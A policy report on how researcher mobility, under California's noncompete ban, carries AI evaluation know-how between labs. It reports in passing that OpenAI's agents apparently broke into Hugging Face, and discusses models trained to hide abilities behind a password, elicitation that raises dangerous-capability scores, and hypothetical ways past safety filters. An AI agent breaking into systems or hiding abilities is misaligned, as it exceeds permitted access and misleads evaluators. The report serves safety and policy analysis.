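# Noncompete bans and researcher mobility as a channel for AI evaluation know-how

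## Noncompete bans, job moves and what evaluators learn

A noncompete agreement is a contract term that bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. Most American states enforce such terms if the period and the area are reasonable, according to *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide to Californian employment rules by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw. California does not enforce them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that develop the most capable AI models ("labs"), have their headquarters in San Francisco, so someone who tests models for dangerous abilities at one can resign on a Friday and start at the other on Monday, taking what they have learned with them.

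WSGR, a Californian law firm, traces the state's ban on noncompetes to an 1872 statute, now section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code. Counsel Stack's *California § 16600* gives the current text: outside a few listed exceptions, "every contract by which anyone is restrained from engaging in a lawful profession ...". An employee's promise not to join a competitor after leaving is therefore void. The exceptions mostly concern owners who sell a business and partners who split up, so they do not apply to an ordinary salaried researcher.

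The words "to that extent" mean that the rest of the contract survives. WSGR notes that clauses against disclosing trade secrets remain fully enforceable. A lab can therefore still enforce a confidentiality agreement, under which a departing employee may work anywhere but may not disclose or use specified information.

In London, where noncompetes are not banned, Google DeepMind has used them to keep staff from joining rivals such as OpenAI or Microsoft for months after they quit, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. Some senior researchers face a full year of garden leave, during which they stay on the payroll but do no work and may not start elsewhere. Heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* gives the same account of the lab's British staff. Both articles rely on Business Insider's interviews with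 former employees, so they are not two independent confirmations.

In California, AI safety researchers can move directly between rival labs. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, became OpenAI's Head of Preparedness early in 2026, a post responsible for severe risks from its models. At about the same time, Andrea Vallone left OpenAI after three years to join Anthropic's alignment team. She reports there to Jan Leike, a former head of safety research at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Neither article suggests that anyone took anything improperly. A safety job title is also a poor guide to how much dangerous knowledge a person holds, since Vallone's recent research concerned how a model should respond to users in emotional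 distress, which has little to do with weapons or cyberattacks.

### What evaluators do

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Labs run these tests on their own models before release, and governments run them too. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested leading systems since November 2023, in areas that its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes as critical to national security and public safety. UK AISI argues that one reason for states to run their own tests is that state-backed evaluators can draw on national-security information and expertise. The other evaluators are independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research.

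Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that labs often restrict external evaluators to "black-box" access, which lets them question the model and read its answers but not examine its internal workings. External evaluators also have little time. Apollo Research and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A lab's own evaluators are likely to know much more about its models than any external evaluator, and they are the people a rival lab would most naturally hire.

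Much of the work is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can add up four hundred restaurant bills. She asks it directly and gets a slightly wrong total, but the same model gets the total right when she lets it write and run a short program. Another way to get more out of it is to collect ten answers and keep the most common one.

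UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques of this sort, along with having several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. It mentions research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would have. The institute does not name the research, and the gain must vary a lot between tasks, but even the low end would be enough to turn a reassuring test result into a worrying one.

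So a test result always depends on how much effort and skill the testers put into eliciting what the model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation method is really a claim about one testing configuration. One lab's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), similarly treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because the techniques keep improving.

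It is hard to say how far a model's true ability might lie above the bound. METR (2024) tried to estimate roughly how much modest extra effort could add on fairly easy tasks, using agents (programs that let a model act step by step) built on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Those models are long obsolete, but the reason for the exercise still holds. METR wanted evaluators to leave a safety margin because the developer might improve a model before the next test, or a malicious outsider might steal it and improve it. Another approach is to test elicitation techniques on models whose hidden abilities are already known. *The Elicitation Game* describes language models trained to hide certain abilities until the user supplies a password, which lets researchers check how much each technique recovers. It also notes that people have sometimes found latent abilities in real models long after release.

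A safety test needs good elicitation to be worth running, and an attacker would need the same skill to get dangerous help from a model. UK AISI deliberately uses this overlap, matching its elicitation to the skills and resources of different kinds of malicious user. An evaluator who changes jobs takes along a skill that could be used for safety testing or for misuse.

### Files, remembered facts and skill

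Some of that ability is tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that people cannot fully write down and that passes mainly through working together. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. Elicitation involves a good deal of it. UK AISI calls the work "part science, part craft" and says current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. It responded with a checklist that covers such things as baselines, pilot studies and fixing glaring failures, but it relies on evolving norms and a working group for the more intuitive parts. This split is evidence that only some of the craft can be written down, at least for now.

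Evaluation know-how is what evaluators know about how to test models and what the tests found, written down or not. People who leave an employer can take it with them as files, remembered facts or skill. The files might be test questions, transcripts or code. A remembered fact might be that an unreleased model passed a particular test, or that a certain kind of request slipped past its safety filter. A skilled evaluator can tell from a failed run whether the model lacks the ability or the tools were badly set up.

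The law treats these very differently. Under the U.S. Code (2021), a trade secret can be information of nearly any kind, "whether tangible or intangible", provided that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and that it has economic value because others do not know it. The law is easiest to apply to files that meet these conditions. Copying a confidential test suite to a private drive and using it at the next job is close to a textbook example of misappropriation, which means wrongfully acquiring, disclosing or using another's trade secret.

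Courts have disagreed about whether employees who change jobs may use what they remember. A New York court held in 1911 that it had no power to make such an employee "wipe clean the slate of his memory". *Can't Get It out of My Head* (Murphy, 2023) contrasts that case with later ones in Arkansas, Ohio and Washington, where courts decided that a customer list can be a trade secret whether or not the departing employee wrote it down. In the Washington case, two defendants who had done essentially the same thing paid very different damages because one of them claimed to have memorized his top fifty customers.

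Murphy proposes that courts consider the person's state of mind. The statutes require that the person know, or have reason to know, that a secret was acquired by improper means. Someone who remembers a fact but not its source, or who sincerely believes it is a new idea, may not meet that requirement. An evaluator who suggests a prompt format in her second week at a new lab could easily be in that position. However, Murphy says judges apply the knowledge requirement inconsistently and sometimes ignore it.

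Confidentiality agreements cover what a worker remembers more directly, because their terms can include information in any form. Murphy cites an estimate that about 57 per cent of American workers definitely or probably have such an agreement.

CalChamber's *Trade Secrets*, an employers' guide, explains that Californian employees may use the general knowledge, skill and experience they gained in an earlier job, so long as they do not use the former employer's trade secrets. Steptoe's *Total Recall*, a law firm's commentary, acknowledges that general knowledge and memorised secrets can be difficult to tell apart. In evaluation, for example, "Models like this one fail when a tool returns too much text, so trim it" might be a finding about one lab's unreleased system or ordinary craft. A lab's claim to a method becomes weaker as an evaluator absorbs it more thoroughly.

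A noncompete restrains the person, so nobody has to sort out which knowledge a researcher may take to a rival. While it lasts, the researcher can't bring the rival any of what they know, including knowledge that nobody could have listed in a contract. Garden leave has the same effect for as long as the employer keeps paying the salary.

| Restriction | Files | Remembered facts | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
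| Trade-secret law | Yes, if the contents qualify | Often, but courts differ | No |
| Confidentiality agreement | Yes, within its terms | Yes, within its terms | No |
| Noncompete (void in California) | Only by keeping the person away from rivals | Only by keeping the person away from rivals | Only by keeping the person away from rivals |

### Secrecy without state secrets

Labs have commercial reasons to keep evaluation results private, and more justifiable security reasons. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who can retrain a model and inspect its safety filters obtains security-critical information about harmful capabilities, ways around the safeguards and weaknesses in the filters. This information would help an attacker. The same access can expose details of a model's design that competitors would like to have, and an alarming result can damage a lab's reputation if it gets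 out. An outsider cannot easily tell which of these reasons is behind a refusal to publish.

A government would classify information this sensitive and could prosecute whoever leaked it, but a lab can do neither. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, which GovInfo publishes, officials may classify information only if the United States government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. A private company's tests of its own model, run for its own purposes, ordinarily meet none of those conditions. A lab's work for a government agency might meet one, as might some of the information that a government institute's staff handle.

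The remaining protections are contracts and internal rules. Charnock and colleagues list the usual ones for outside evaluators: non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what the task requires, and logs of who opened which file. Such measures also count as the "reasonable measures" a lab must take for its information to qualify as a trade secret.

Stealing a trade secret can also be a federal crime. Waks, in a law-journal note, describes the Economic Espionage Act as the first federal statute to make it one. But a prosecutor has to prove that there was a trade secret. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, requires among other things that the information actually be secret and that the owner have taken reasonable measures to guard it. The definition has no test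 for danger, so a fact that would be very useful to a terrorist but worth nothing to a competitor could fall outside it.

### How much travels, and could a contract slow it?

Hazardous know-how is the part of evaluation know-how that would help someone cause harm or build a dangerous capability sooner. Anyone trying to contain it first needs to establish how much of it spreads when people change jobs. Even if a lot does, contracts might not be able to slow it. Job moves are also only one channel. Charnock and colleagues observe that evaluators who work for several labs in turn could accidentally pass tacit knowledge between those labs, and this could happen without anyone resigning.

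A lab that loses a researcher will more naturally ask what the loss costs the business, but that cost can be a misleading guide to the risk to the public. Losing a star who makes models faster or more pleasant to use may be very expensive without endangering anyone. A junior tester who remembers one reliable way past a safety filter may pose a greater risk, even if cheap to replace. Hiring a successor repairs the commercial damage, but the person who left still has the knowledge. The risk also depends on where that person goes, since a rival lab may use what it learns to test its own models better, which hurts the old employer but benefits the public. When know-how does contribute to an attack, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in the employment contract.

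California's statute draws no such distinction. It applies to contracts that restrain a person from lawful work, and it "does not include any form of the word 'compete'", as a federal appeals court observed in a 2015 decision quoted in Trellis' *Covenants Not to Compete in California*. A lab that barred its evaluators from joining rivals purely out of concern for public safety would face the same restriction as one that wanted to keep its best people.

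## Listing what a departing evaluator knows and which parts are hazardous

A lab that has just lost an evaluator would do better to list what she knows than to check which files she opened, because file logs won't show most of what she learned. Most of an evaluator's know-how falls into six categories: elicitation methods, private test tasks and the rules for grading them, unpublished results, weak points in the model's safeguards, things the team tried without success, and judgement about which tests matter.

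For each entry, the lab should note whether the evaluator holds it as a file, a remembered fact or a skill, because the law treats these very differently. It should also note how soon the entry will go out of date and whether an outsider could get much the same thing from public sources. The hazardous entries are those that would help someone cause harm, are still current and have no good public substitute.

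Elicitation methods are the hardest entry to judge, because their worth depends on how far they can move a test result.

### How a better set-up changes a score

The clearest public example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test with nothing dangerous in it. It is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. To play, a language model needs a harness, a program that shows it the board, passes its moves to the game and determines how much of the earlier play the model sees on each turn.

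OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the official harness lowered the score of the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model writes private reasoning before each move. The harness deleted that reasoning after the move, so on the next turn the model had only a list of past moves with brief notes and had to work the game out again. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it. The same model then scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, up from 13.3 per cent, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

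OpenAI had an interest in finding a higher score for its own model, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, also found a large gap between harnesses when it ran a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9 per cent on a "Provider Adapter" harness, which preserves the reasoning and summarises long conversations.

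Those are the best scores on each harness, and they come from different reasoning settings. With both set to "high", the gap is wider, at 54.8 against 99.9 per cent. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the adapter. The 99.9 per cent run also cost less than the 62.7 per cent one, about $19,000 against $26,000.

ARC Prize publishes both figures because the Standard harness compares every company's models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with features its maker designed for it. Neither figure is a definitive measure of the model's ability, but in a test for dangerous capabilities the higher one usually matters more, since an attacker can use whichever set-up works.

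An evaluator who had noticed the deleted reasoning while it was still secret could have told a new employer about it in one sentence. OpenAI published its explanation on 29 July 2026, and after that anyone could read about it on the company's website.

### What elicitation adds in cyber tests

Tests of hacking ability show large gains too. For UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and Irregular, an AI security company, each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private cyber tasks, allowing far longer attempts than usual. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens (fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both condensed the history so that the models could keep track of a long attempt.

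The newer models made better use of larger token budgets. Models solved about 8 per cent of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The institute gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, which could put it over a safety threshold. The samples were too small to give precise success rates, and the testers could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the surrounding software and how much from the model.

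UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the gain from a larger token budget as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that a model has an 80 per cent chance of completing. For the best current models on narrow cyber tasks, the horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, but on a set of health questions every model levelled off within its usual budget. UK AISI thinks extra budget helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, so the cyber figures may be a poor guide to biological weapons.

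This kind of elicitation depends more on money than on skill, and even at UK AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average attempt cost only about $10. A departing evaluator may know that a bigger budget helps, but the British government has already published that finding.

Some gains need no insider. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) improved a cyber agent's score on one set of exercises by more than 40 per cent relative to its starting point, using eight hours on a single high-end chip and no outside help.

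Outsiders can also learn much of the craft quickly. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe how GPT-4o had scored up to 40 per cent on a public hacking benchmark before another team spent five weeks on elicitation and reached 92 per cent. Petrov and Volkov then opened a hacking competition to outside AI teams, with $7,500 in prizes. One individual spent 17 hours building an agent that solved 19 of the 20 challenges, the same number as a team from a frontier lab and a team that had put about 500 hours into its software.

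In a harder contest the following week, the 500-hour agent solved 20 of 62 challenges, while the best of the organisers' own agents, which had also solved 19 of 20 the week before, solved 5. Petrov and Volkov blame their software, which they had not built to handle external machines. Only two teams took part, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the idea that a weekend of clever work helps a lot with self-contained puzzles and less with realistic targets.

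Published documents close part of the remaining gap. The safety framework that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reviews on this point lists fine-tuning, multi-agent set-ups and prompt optimisation, but omits specifics such as how much computing power the fine-tuning used. It is also hard to explain in a document when an evaluator should stop trying to raise a score. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says there will always be another way to raise it, and treats the right amount of effort as an open question. An experienced evaluator has at least some sense of where the next gain is likely to come from, and the inventory should list that as a skill.

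### Filling in the other entries

Private tasks and their grading rules exist mostly as files, though an evaluator will remember the gist of the ones she wrote. They become less useful as models improve. UK AISI reported in May 2026 that some of the latest models had reached the limit of what its narrow cyber suite could measure. When it lifted its cap of 2.5 million tokens, the models succeeded so often that it could no longer calculate a time horizon. If a rival obtained such a suite, its own best model might soon solve every task. The hundreds of public hacking competitions held each year are a partial substitute, but a model may have seen their problems and solutions during training.

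Knowledge of a weakness in a lab's safeguards is dangerous only while the weakness exists, so the lab can end the danger by fixing it. If other companies' filters have the same weakness, the knowledge stays dangerous until they fix it too.

A departing evaluator who remembers what failed can save a new team from repeating dead ends, but this knowledge is easy to leave off the list because it doesn't look like an asset. UK AISI has its researchers report negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat the work. The evaluator may also know why a run failed, which the score doesn't show. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that software bugs can interfere with a task, and that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would raise it.

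Nobody seems to have measured how quickly any of this knowledge goes out of date. The periods in the table are estimates based on the assumption that labs will keep releasing new models every few months.

| Entry | Form | Goes out of date | Public substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation methods | Files, facts and skill | Settings for one model in months; general skill in years | Good for common techniques, poor for details |
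| Private tasks and grading rules | Mostly files | In about a year, as models start to pass everything | Partial |
| Unpublished results | Facts | When the lab publishes, or a public model does the same | None until then |
| Weak points in safeguards | Facts | When the lab fixes them | None, if only the lab knows |
| What failed | Facts and skill | In months, since the next model may succeed | Very little |
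| Judgement about which tests matter | Skill | In years | Partial, from checklists and published evaluations |

### Whether skill still has to travel in person

The idea that skill moves with people rather than papers owes a lot to *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which traced how seven British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was by then considerable. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. Of the twelve links in his diagram, four involved a person moving for a long period.

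Collins later gave one reason in a *Physics Today* Q&A. One wire had to be short, but the circuit diagram did not show its length. People working from the diagram put a heavy component on the bench, where it seemed to belong, and this made the wire too long. Visitors to a working laser saw an awkward metal frame holding the component up near the electrode, and they built similar frames.

Personal contact could also reveal which instructions to ignore. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which another laboratory found impossible. A third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

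Much of this difficulty disappears when the thing to copy is software. A complete copy of a harness leaves out no component, so with the same model and settings it should behave much like the original. The two settings that tripled OpenAI's score can be described in one sentence. Trying again after a failure takes dollars and hours rather than months at a workbench, so a team without the skill can acquire it faster. The laser study's lesson still applies to adapting a method to a new model or a new kind of task, which is where the organisers' agent ran into trouble in the second hacking contest.

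Nuclear weapons provide more mixed evidence for tacit knowledge than people often assume. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi discuss the case in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, a version of their 1995 article. The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and set out to copy it, but the work still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain took five, even though more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and had written a manual from memory.

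Both countries also had to produce the nuclear material, which contributed to these delays. MacKenzie admits that the first tests by new nuclear states all seem to have worked, which counts against the view that only experienced designers have the essential knowledge. The Soviet Union, France and China all succeeded without much personal contact with an earlier weapons team. Experienced people may have saved effort, but a determined state could manage without them.

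The British experience is probably the more useful one for a lab. Los Alamos divided up its work and none of the British visitors saw all of it, so they came home with gaps in their knowledge. A large AI lab also divides its work, so a departing evaluator takes knowledge of her own part, and several who leave for the same rival may take most of the rest.

Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, also describe a case closer to software. American weapons designers used programs of up to a million lines, but were emphatic that the programs did not remove the need for human judgement. This is only partly true of AI evaluation. Weapons designers have to judge how a program's approximation differs from a real explosion, whereas an AI evaluator can readily rerun the actual model. She still needs judgement to decide whether success in a simulated network means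 anything for a real one.

Biological weapons are different again, because the last steps happen in a laboratory. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, draws on the American and Soviet programmes to argue that success depended on how a programme organised and managed its work, as well as on having the right information and expertise. Ouagrham-Gormley found the same constraints in smaller efforts, including that of the Japanese terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo, and argues that secrecy makes them worse by restricting how knowledge spreads inside a covert programme. An evaluator who passes on how to get good biology answers out of a model does not also give the recipient laboratory skills or a functioning team.

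Researchers disagree about how long that barrier will last. Revill and Jefferson, writing about bioterrorism, argue that information technology has already eroded part of it. George Mason University (2024) reports Ouagrham-Gormley's view that AI does not overcome it, because new tools require new expertise. That report dates from January 2024, and models have improved so much since then that her view needs fresh evidence. *Bioweapons proliferation*, a study of scientists from a former Soviet facility in Kazakhstan, warns that existing ideas of tacit knowledge are too crude to settle policy. It seems safest to assume that tacit knowledge gives some protection in biology and rather little in hacking.

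### Who ends up with it

Suppose the evaluator can recreate a fair part of a private set of cyber tasks from memory. A rival lab with its own evaluators could use the tasks to give its models a harder test, and may discover a dangerous ability before release instead of after. That benefit disappears if the rival trains its model on the tasks, because the model would then be more likely to score high and a high score would prove very little.

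Elicitation methods are more of a problem, even at a careful rival, because the methods that get the most out of a model in a test also tend to improve the product. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, already use the two settings that raised OpenAI's puzzle score. An evaluator who improves a rival's safety tests may therefore also speed up the rival's next release.

If the evaluator joins a start-up with weak security, much of the risk of theft depends on what she writes down. On her first day, most of her know-how is in her head, where a thief cannot copy it. Six months later, she has turned it into a working harness, a set of tasks and notes about what to avoid, all stored on the start-up's servers. Because this know-how is easy to turn into software, it may be protected only until she starts doing her new job well. A small company may also have no other evaluators, in which case her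 skill is more likely to be used to make an agent more capable than to check it.

Specific facts are the most useful part of an evaluator's knowledge to a malicious actor, and skills are the least. A well-funded state team could work out general elicitation techniques for itself. A petty criminal might have no use for those techniques, but could immediately use a known way past a safety filter. Few evaluators are likely to go and work for either, so the knowledge is more likely to reach them through theft from the evaluator's next employer or an indiscreet conversation. A lab that asks only where its evaluator is going next will miss both risks.

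### Why "this model can do it" is the easiest thing to carry

An evaluator can pass on a bare result in one sentence, and neither she nor her listener needs a file or any particular skill. Her old employer's logs will not record the disclosure. She may even reveal the result without stating it, by urging her new colleagues to test for something that none of them had thought worth testing.

Knowing that something can be done is useful because it removes the fear of wasting effort. Most British scientists first heard about the TEA laser from a short note in *New Scientist*, which had far too little detail for them to build one but showed that someone had. One of the Canadians told Collins that a published article always shows "that you've done it" without including enough for anyone else to do it. According to MacKenzie, many people in France thought only a superpower could build an atomic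 bomb, until Britain tested one in 1952. The French government committed itself to building its own two years later. Fuchs gave the Soviets much more than the knowledge that a bomb could be built, but part of the value was similar, since his information gave them the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

In cyber testing, this kind of knowledge has monetary value. In the study by UK AISI and Irregular, models solved some tasks only near the end of very long attempts, but a long attempt can also waste money on a run that has already gone wrong. A team that doesn't know whether the model can solve a task has to guess when to give up, while knowing that another lab's model has solved it lets the team keep paying for the run with more confidence.

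People also very easily leave out the test conditions when they repeat a result. After GPT-6 Astra's release, people widely compared its 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the higher score came from the Provider Adapter and the lower one from the Standard harness. Astra's like-for-like score was 62.7 per cent. The news site admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without the caveat. An evaluator recalling a result in conversation will surely omit the conditions too, since even journalists with the source in front of them did.

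The loss matters more for a negative result than for a positive one. A success shows that a model has a capability even if nobody remembers which harness the testers used, but a model that fails may still have it. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated attack on industrial control systems, but added that the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network it had to get through first. Someone who remembered only the failure might conclude that industrial systems were safe from the model.

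### An invented evaluator

Suppose Ruth has spent two years testing a lab's models for hacking ability and is leaving for a rival that has its own evaluators. She has returned her laptop and kept no files. Her old lab plans to release its next model in two months and will publish the test results then. If the lab filled in the inventory with her at an exit interview, it might look something like this.

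| What Ruth knows | Form | Likely life | Public substitute | At the rival lab | For a malicious actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness settings that suit the unreleased model, and a knack for diagnosing failed runs | Fact and skill | Months for the settings, years for the knack | Fair | Better tests, and probably better products | Some help, if technically able |
| The gist of a dozen private tasks and how the team graded them | Fact | About a year | Partial | Better tests | Little |
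| The new model finished a simulated network attack that earlier ones could not | Fact | Two months | None yet | A reason to test its own model harder, or to hurry | Encouragement, but no access to the model yet |
| One kind of request slips past the safety filter | Fact | Until the lab fixes it | None | A chance to check its own filter | Immediate help |
| Four months of work on a tool that never helped | Fact and skill | About six months | Very little | Saves the same four months | Little |
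| Which tests best predict success against real networks | Skill | Years | Partial | Better tests | Little |

The harness settings and the four wasted months are probably worth most to a competitor, but the filter is more urgent because it is the only entry an unskilled person could immediately use to do harm. The lab can deal with it without asking anything of Ruth by fixing the filter before she leaves. A three-week fix would limit the hazard to three weeks, provided that older versions of the model with the same fault are no longer in use.

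The simulated attack is harder to rank. The rival would learn from it that such an attack is now within reach. It could respond by testing more thoroughly or by developing the same capability in its own model, and an outsider can't know which. Most of the remaining entries would improve the rival's testing. They would look more hazardous if Ruth were joining a start-up with careless security, where the dozen tasks and the harness settings would soon be back in files that somebody could steal.

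## Estimating how much reaches rival developers

An inventory like Ruth's covers one evaluator, and her old lab knows where she is going. To judge how much know-how reaches rivals in general, a lab also has to work out how many people hold each item, how often they leave and where they go. Decent public figures show how often AI researchers as a whole leave and where they go, but hardly any cover evaluators specifically.

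### Where researchers go

The most detailed recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports Zeki's August 2026 analysis of 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for every one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. Google DeepMind hired about 2 for each departure in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023.

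Zeki also found that 60 per cent of those who left DeepMind in the previous twelve months joined three rivals, with 25 per cent going to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Among the rest, several well-known researchers founded their own companies.

The main problem with these figures is that they do not single out evaluators. Zeki counts research scientists, several kinds of engineer and "members of technical staff", a title that labs give to people doing very different work. Evaluators are a small part of that group, and they may leave at a different rate and go to different places. Zeki also excludes managers and executives, so it could miss someone who leaves to run a rival's safety testing. It relies on public information, so it may also undercount people in the jobs it covers.

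Zeki's breakdown of leavers by field is of limited use here, because Nolan's article gives no figure for people who test models. Specialists in large language models and multimodal systems (which handle images or sound as well as text) made up 19.2 per cent of DeepMind's leavers and 15.6 per cent of its joiners. Zeki describes this as a net loss, but DeepMind had about two joiners for each leaver, so it would still have gained more of these specialists than it lost.

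### Moves by people in safety testing

News reports and personal announcements fill a little of the gap. Dylan Scandinaro's move from Anthropic to OpenAI is the clearest case, because his new job is to run the kind of evaluation work this report covers. OpenAI had advertised the post at up to $555,000 a year and announced his appointment on 3 February 2026 (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*). He could use almost anything he remembered about how Anthropic tests its models. But Tang says only that he was on an AI safety team at Anthropic, not how much evaluation he did there.

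Nicholas Carlini moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in March 2025. He works on adversarial machine learning, the study of how to make models misbehave and how to prevent it, so his knowledge is among the more hazardous kinds in the inventory. Carlini (2025) explains in *Career Update* that he left after seven years because DeepMind had made it harder to get security papers approved. He expected Anthropic to publish its safety research, in which case much of his work there would become public anyway.

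Safety researchers can also take jobs making models more capable. Lilian Weng led safety work at OpenAI, then left and co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* cites a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve later ones.

Others have moved to independent evaluators. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports that Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, which had just investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Benton therefore brings knowledge of one lab to an organisation that examines its competitor, but METR does not sell a rival model and has no obvious use for Anthropic's commercial secrets.

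Government institutes recruit from the labs too. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, one of its research directors, came from DeepMind. In *Reflections on AISI*, he announces that he is leaving to start a non-profit research organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area.

The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In April 2026 the department picked Collin Burns to run it. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he would have overseen tests of two former employers' models. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department replaced him while he was still settling in. MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that he was replaced after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

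Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the American institute, including their abilities that bear on national security. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has now appointed him to its board. He remains a government adviser but will stay out of all OpenAI matters and model evaluations in that role. This should stop him from learning anything new about rival models through the government, but he will still remember earlier tests. The announcement does not list the companies whose models he worked on.

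These accounts show that people with relevant knowledge move, often to places where it would be useful, but none shows that anyone passed on a secret. The sample is also badly skewed towards senior people, because the press rarely reports a junior tester's job change.

### What economists have measured

Economists have used patents to try to measure the knowledge that new hires bring with them. A patent cites earlier related inventions, so if a company cites an engineer's old patents much more often after hiring her, she probably brought some knowledge with her.

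Almeida and Kogut (1999) used this approach on important semiconductor inventions. They found that patents citing an invention tended to come from the same region as the invention, but only in some regions, most notably Silicon Valley. Engineers' moves between companies influenced how knowledge spread locally. The study is good evidence that mobility matters in Silicon Valley, where several leading AI labs now operate, but it compares regions and does not measure how much knowledge each hire transfers.

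Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) used the patents of engineers who moved from American companies to foreign ones to study when a hire is most likely to transfer knowledge. Transfer was more likely if the new employer was less committed to its own earlier technology, if the engineer's expertise was far from what the employer already knew, and if she worked outside the employer's core area. If evaluators are similar, a start-up with no testing team would learn more from Ruth than a large lab with one. So the least experienced developer might gain the most from a given hire, even though her old lab is more worried about other rivals.

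Singh and Agrawal (2011) provide the clearest effect size. They compared how often the hiring company cited a recruit's earlier patents before and after the move, and did the same for similar patents whose inventors had not moved there. The second comparison helps account for the fact that a company may hire an engineer because it has already started working in her field, and so would have cited her more anyway. After this adjustment, they estimated that hiring the inventor increased the company's use of her earlier inventions by about 219 per cent, slightly more than tripling it.

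Almost half of the increase came from the recruit building on her own earlier ideas, and her share stayed surprisingly large over time. So her colleagues learned something from her, but much of the knowledge stayed in her own work. A large percentage increase can also start from a very small base, because most companies rarely cite any particular patent.

Applying the 219 per cent to AI evaluators would be a mistake. The study measures how much more a company uses patented ideas after hiring their inventor, but patents are public, so the company could have read them without hiring anyone. A rival may have no access to an unpublished test method until someone who knows it moves, so the relative increase could be far larger.

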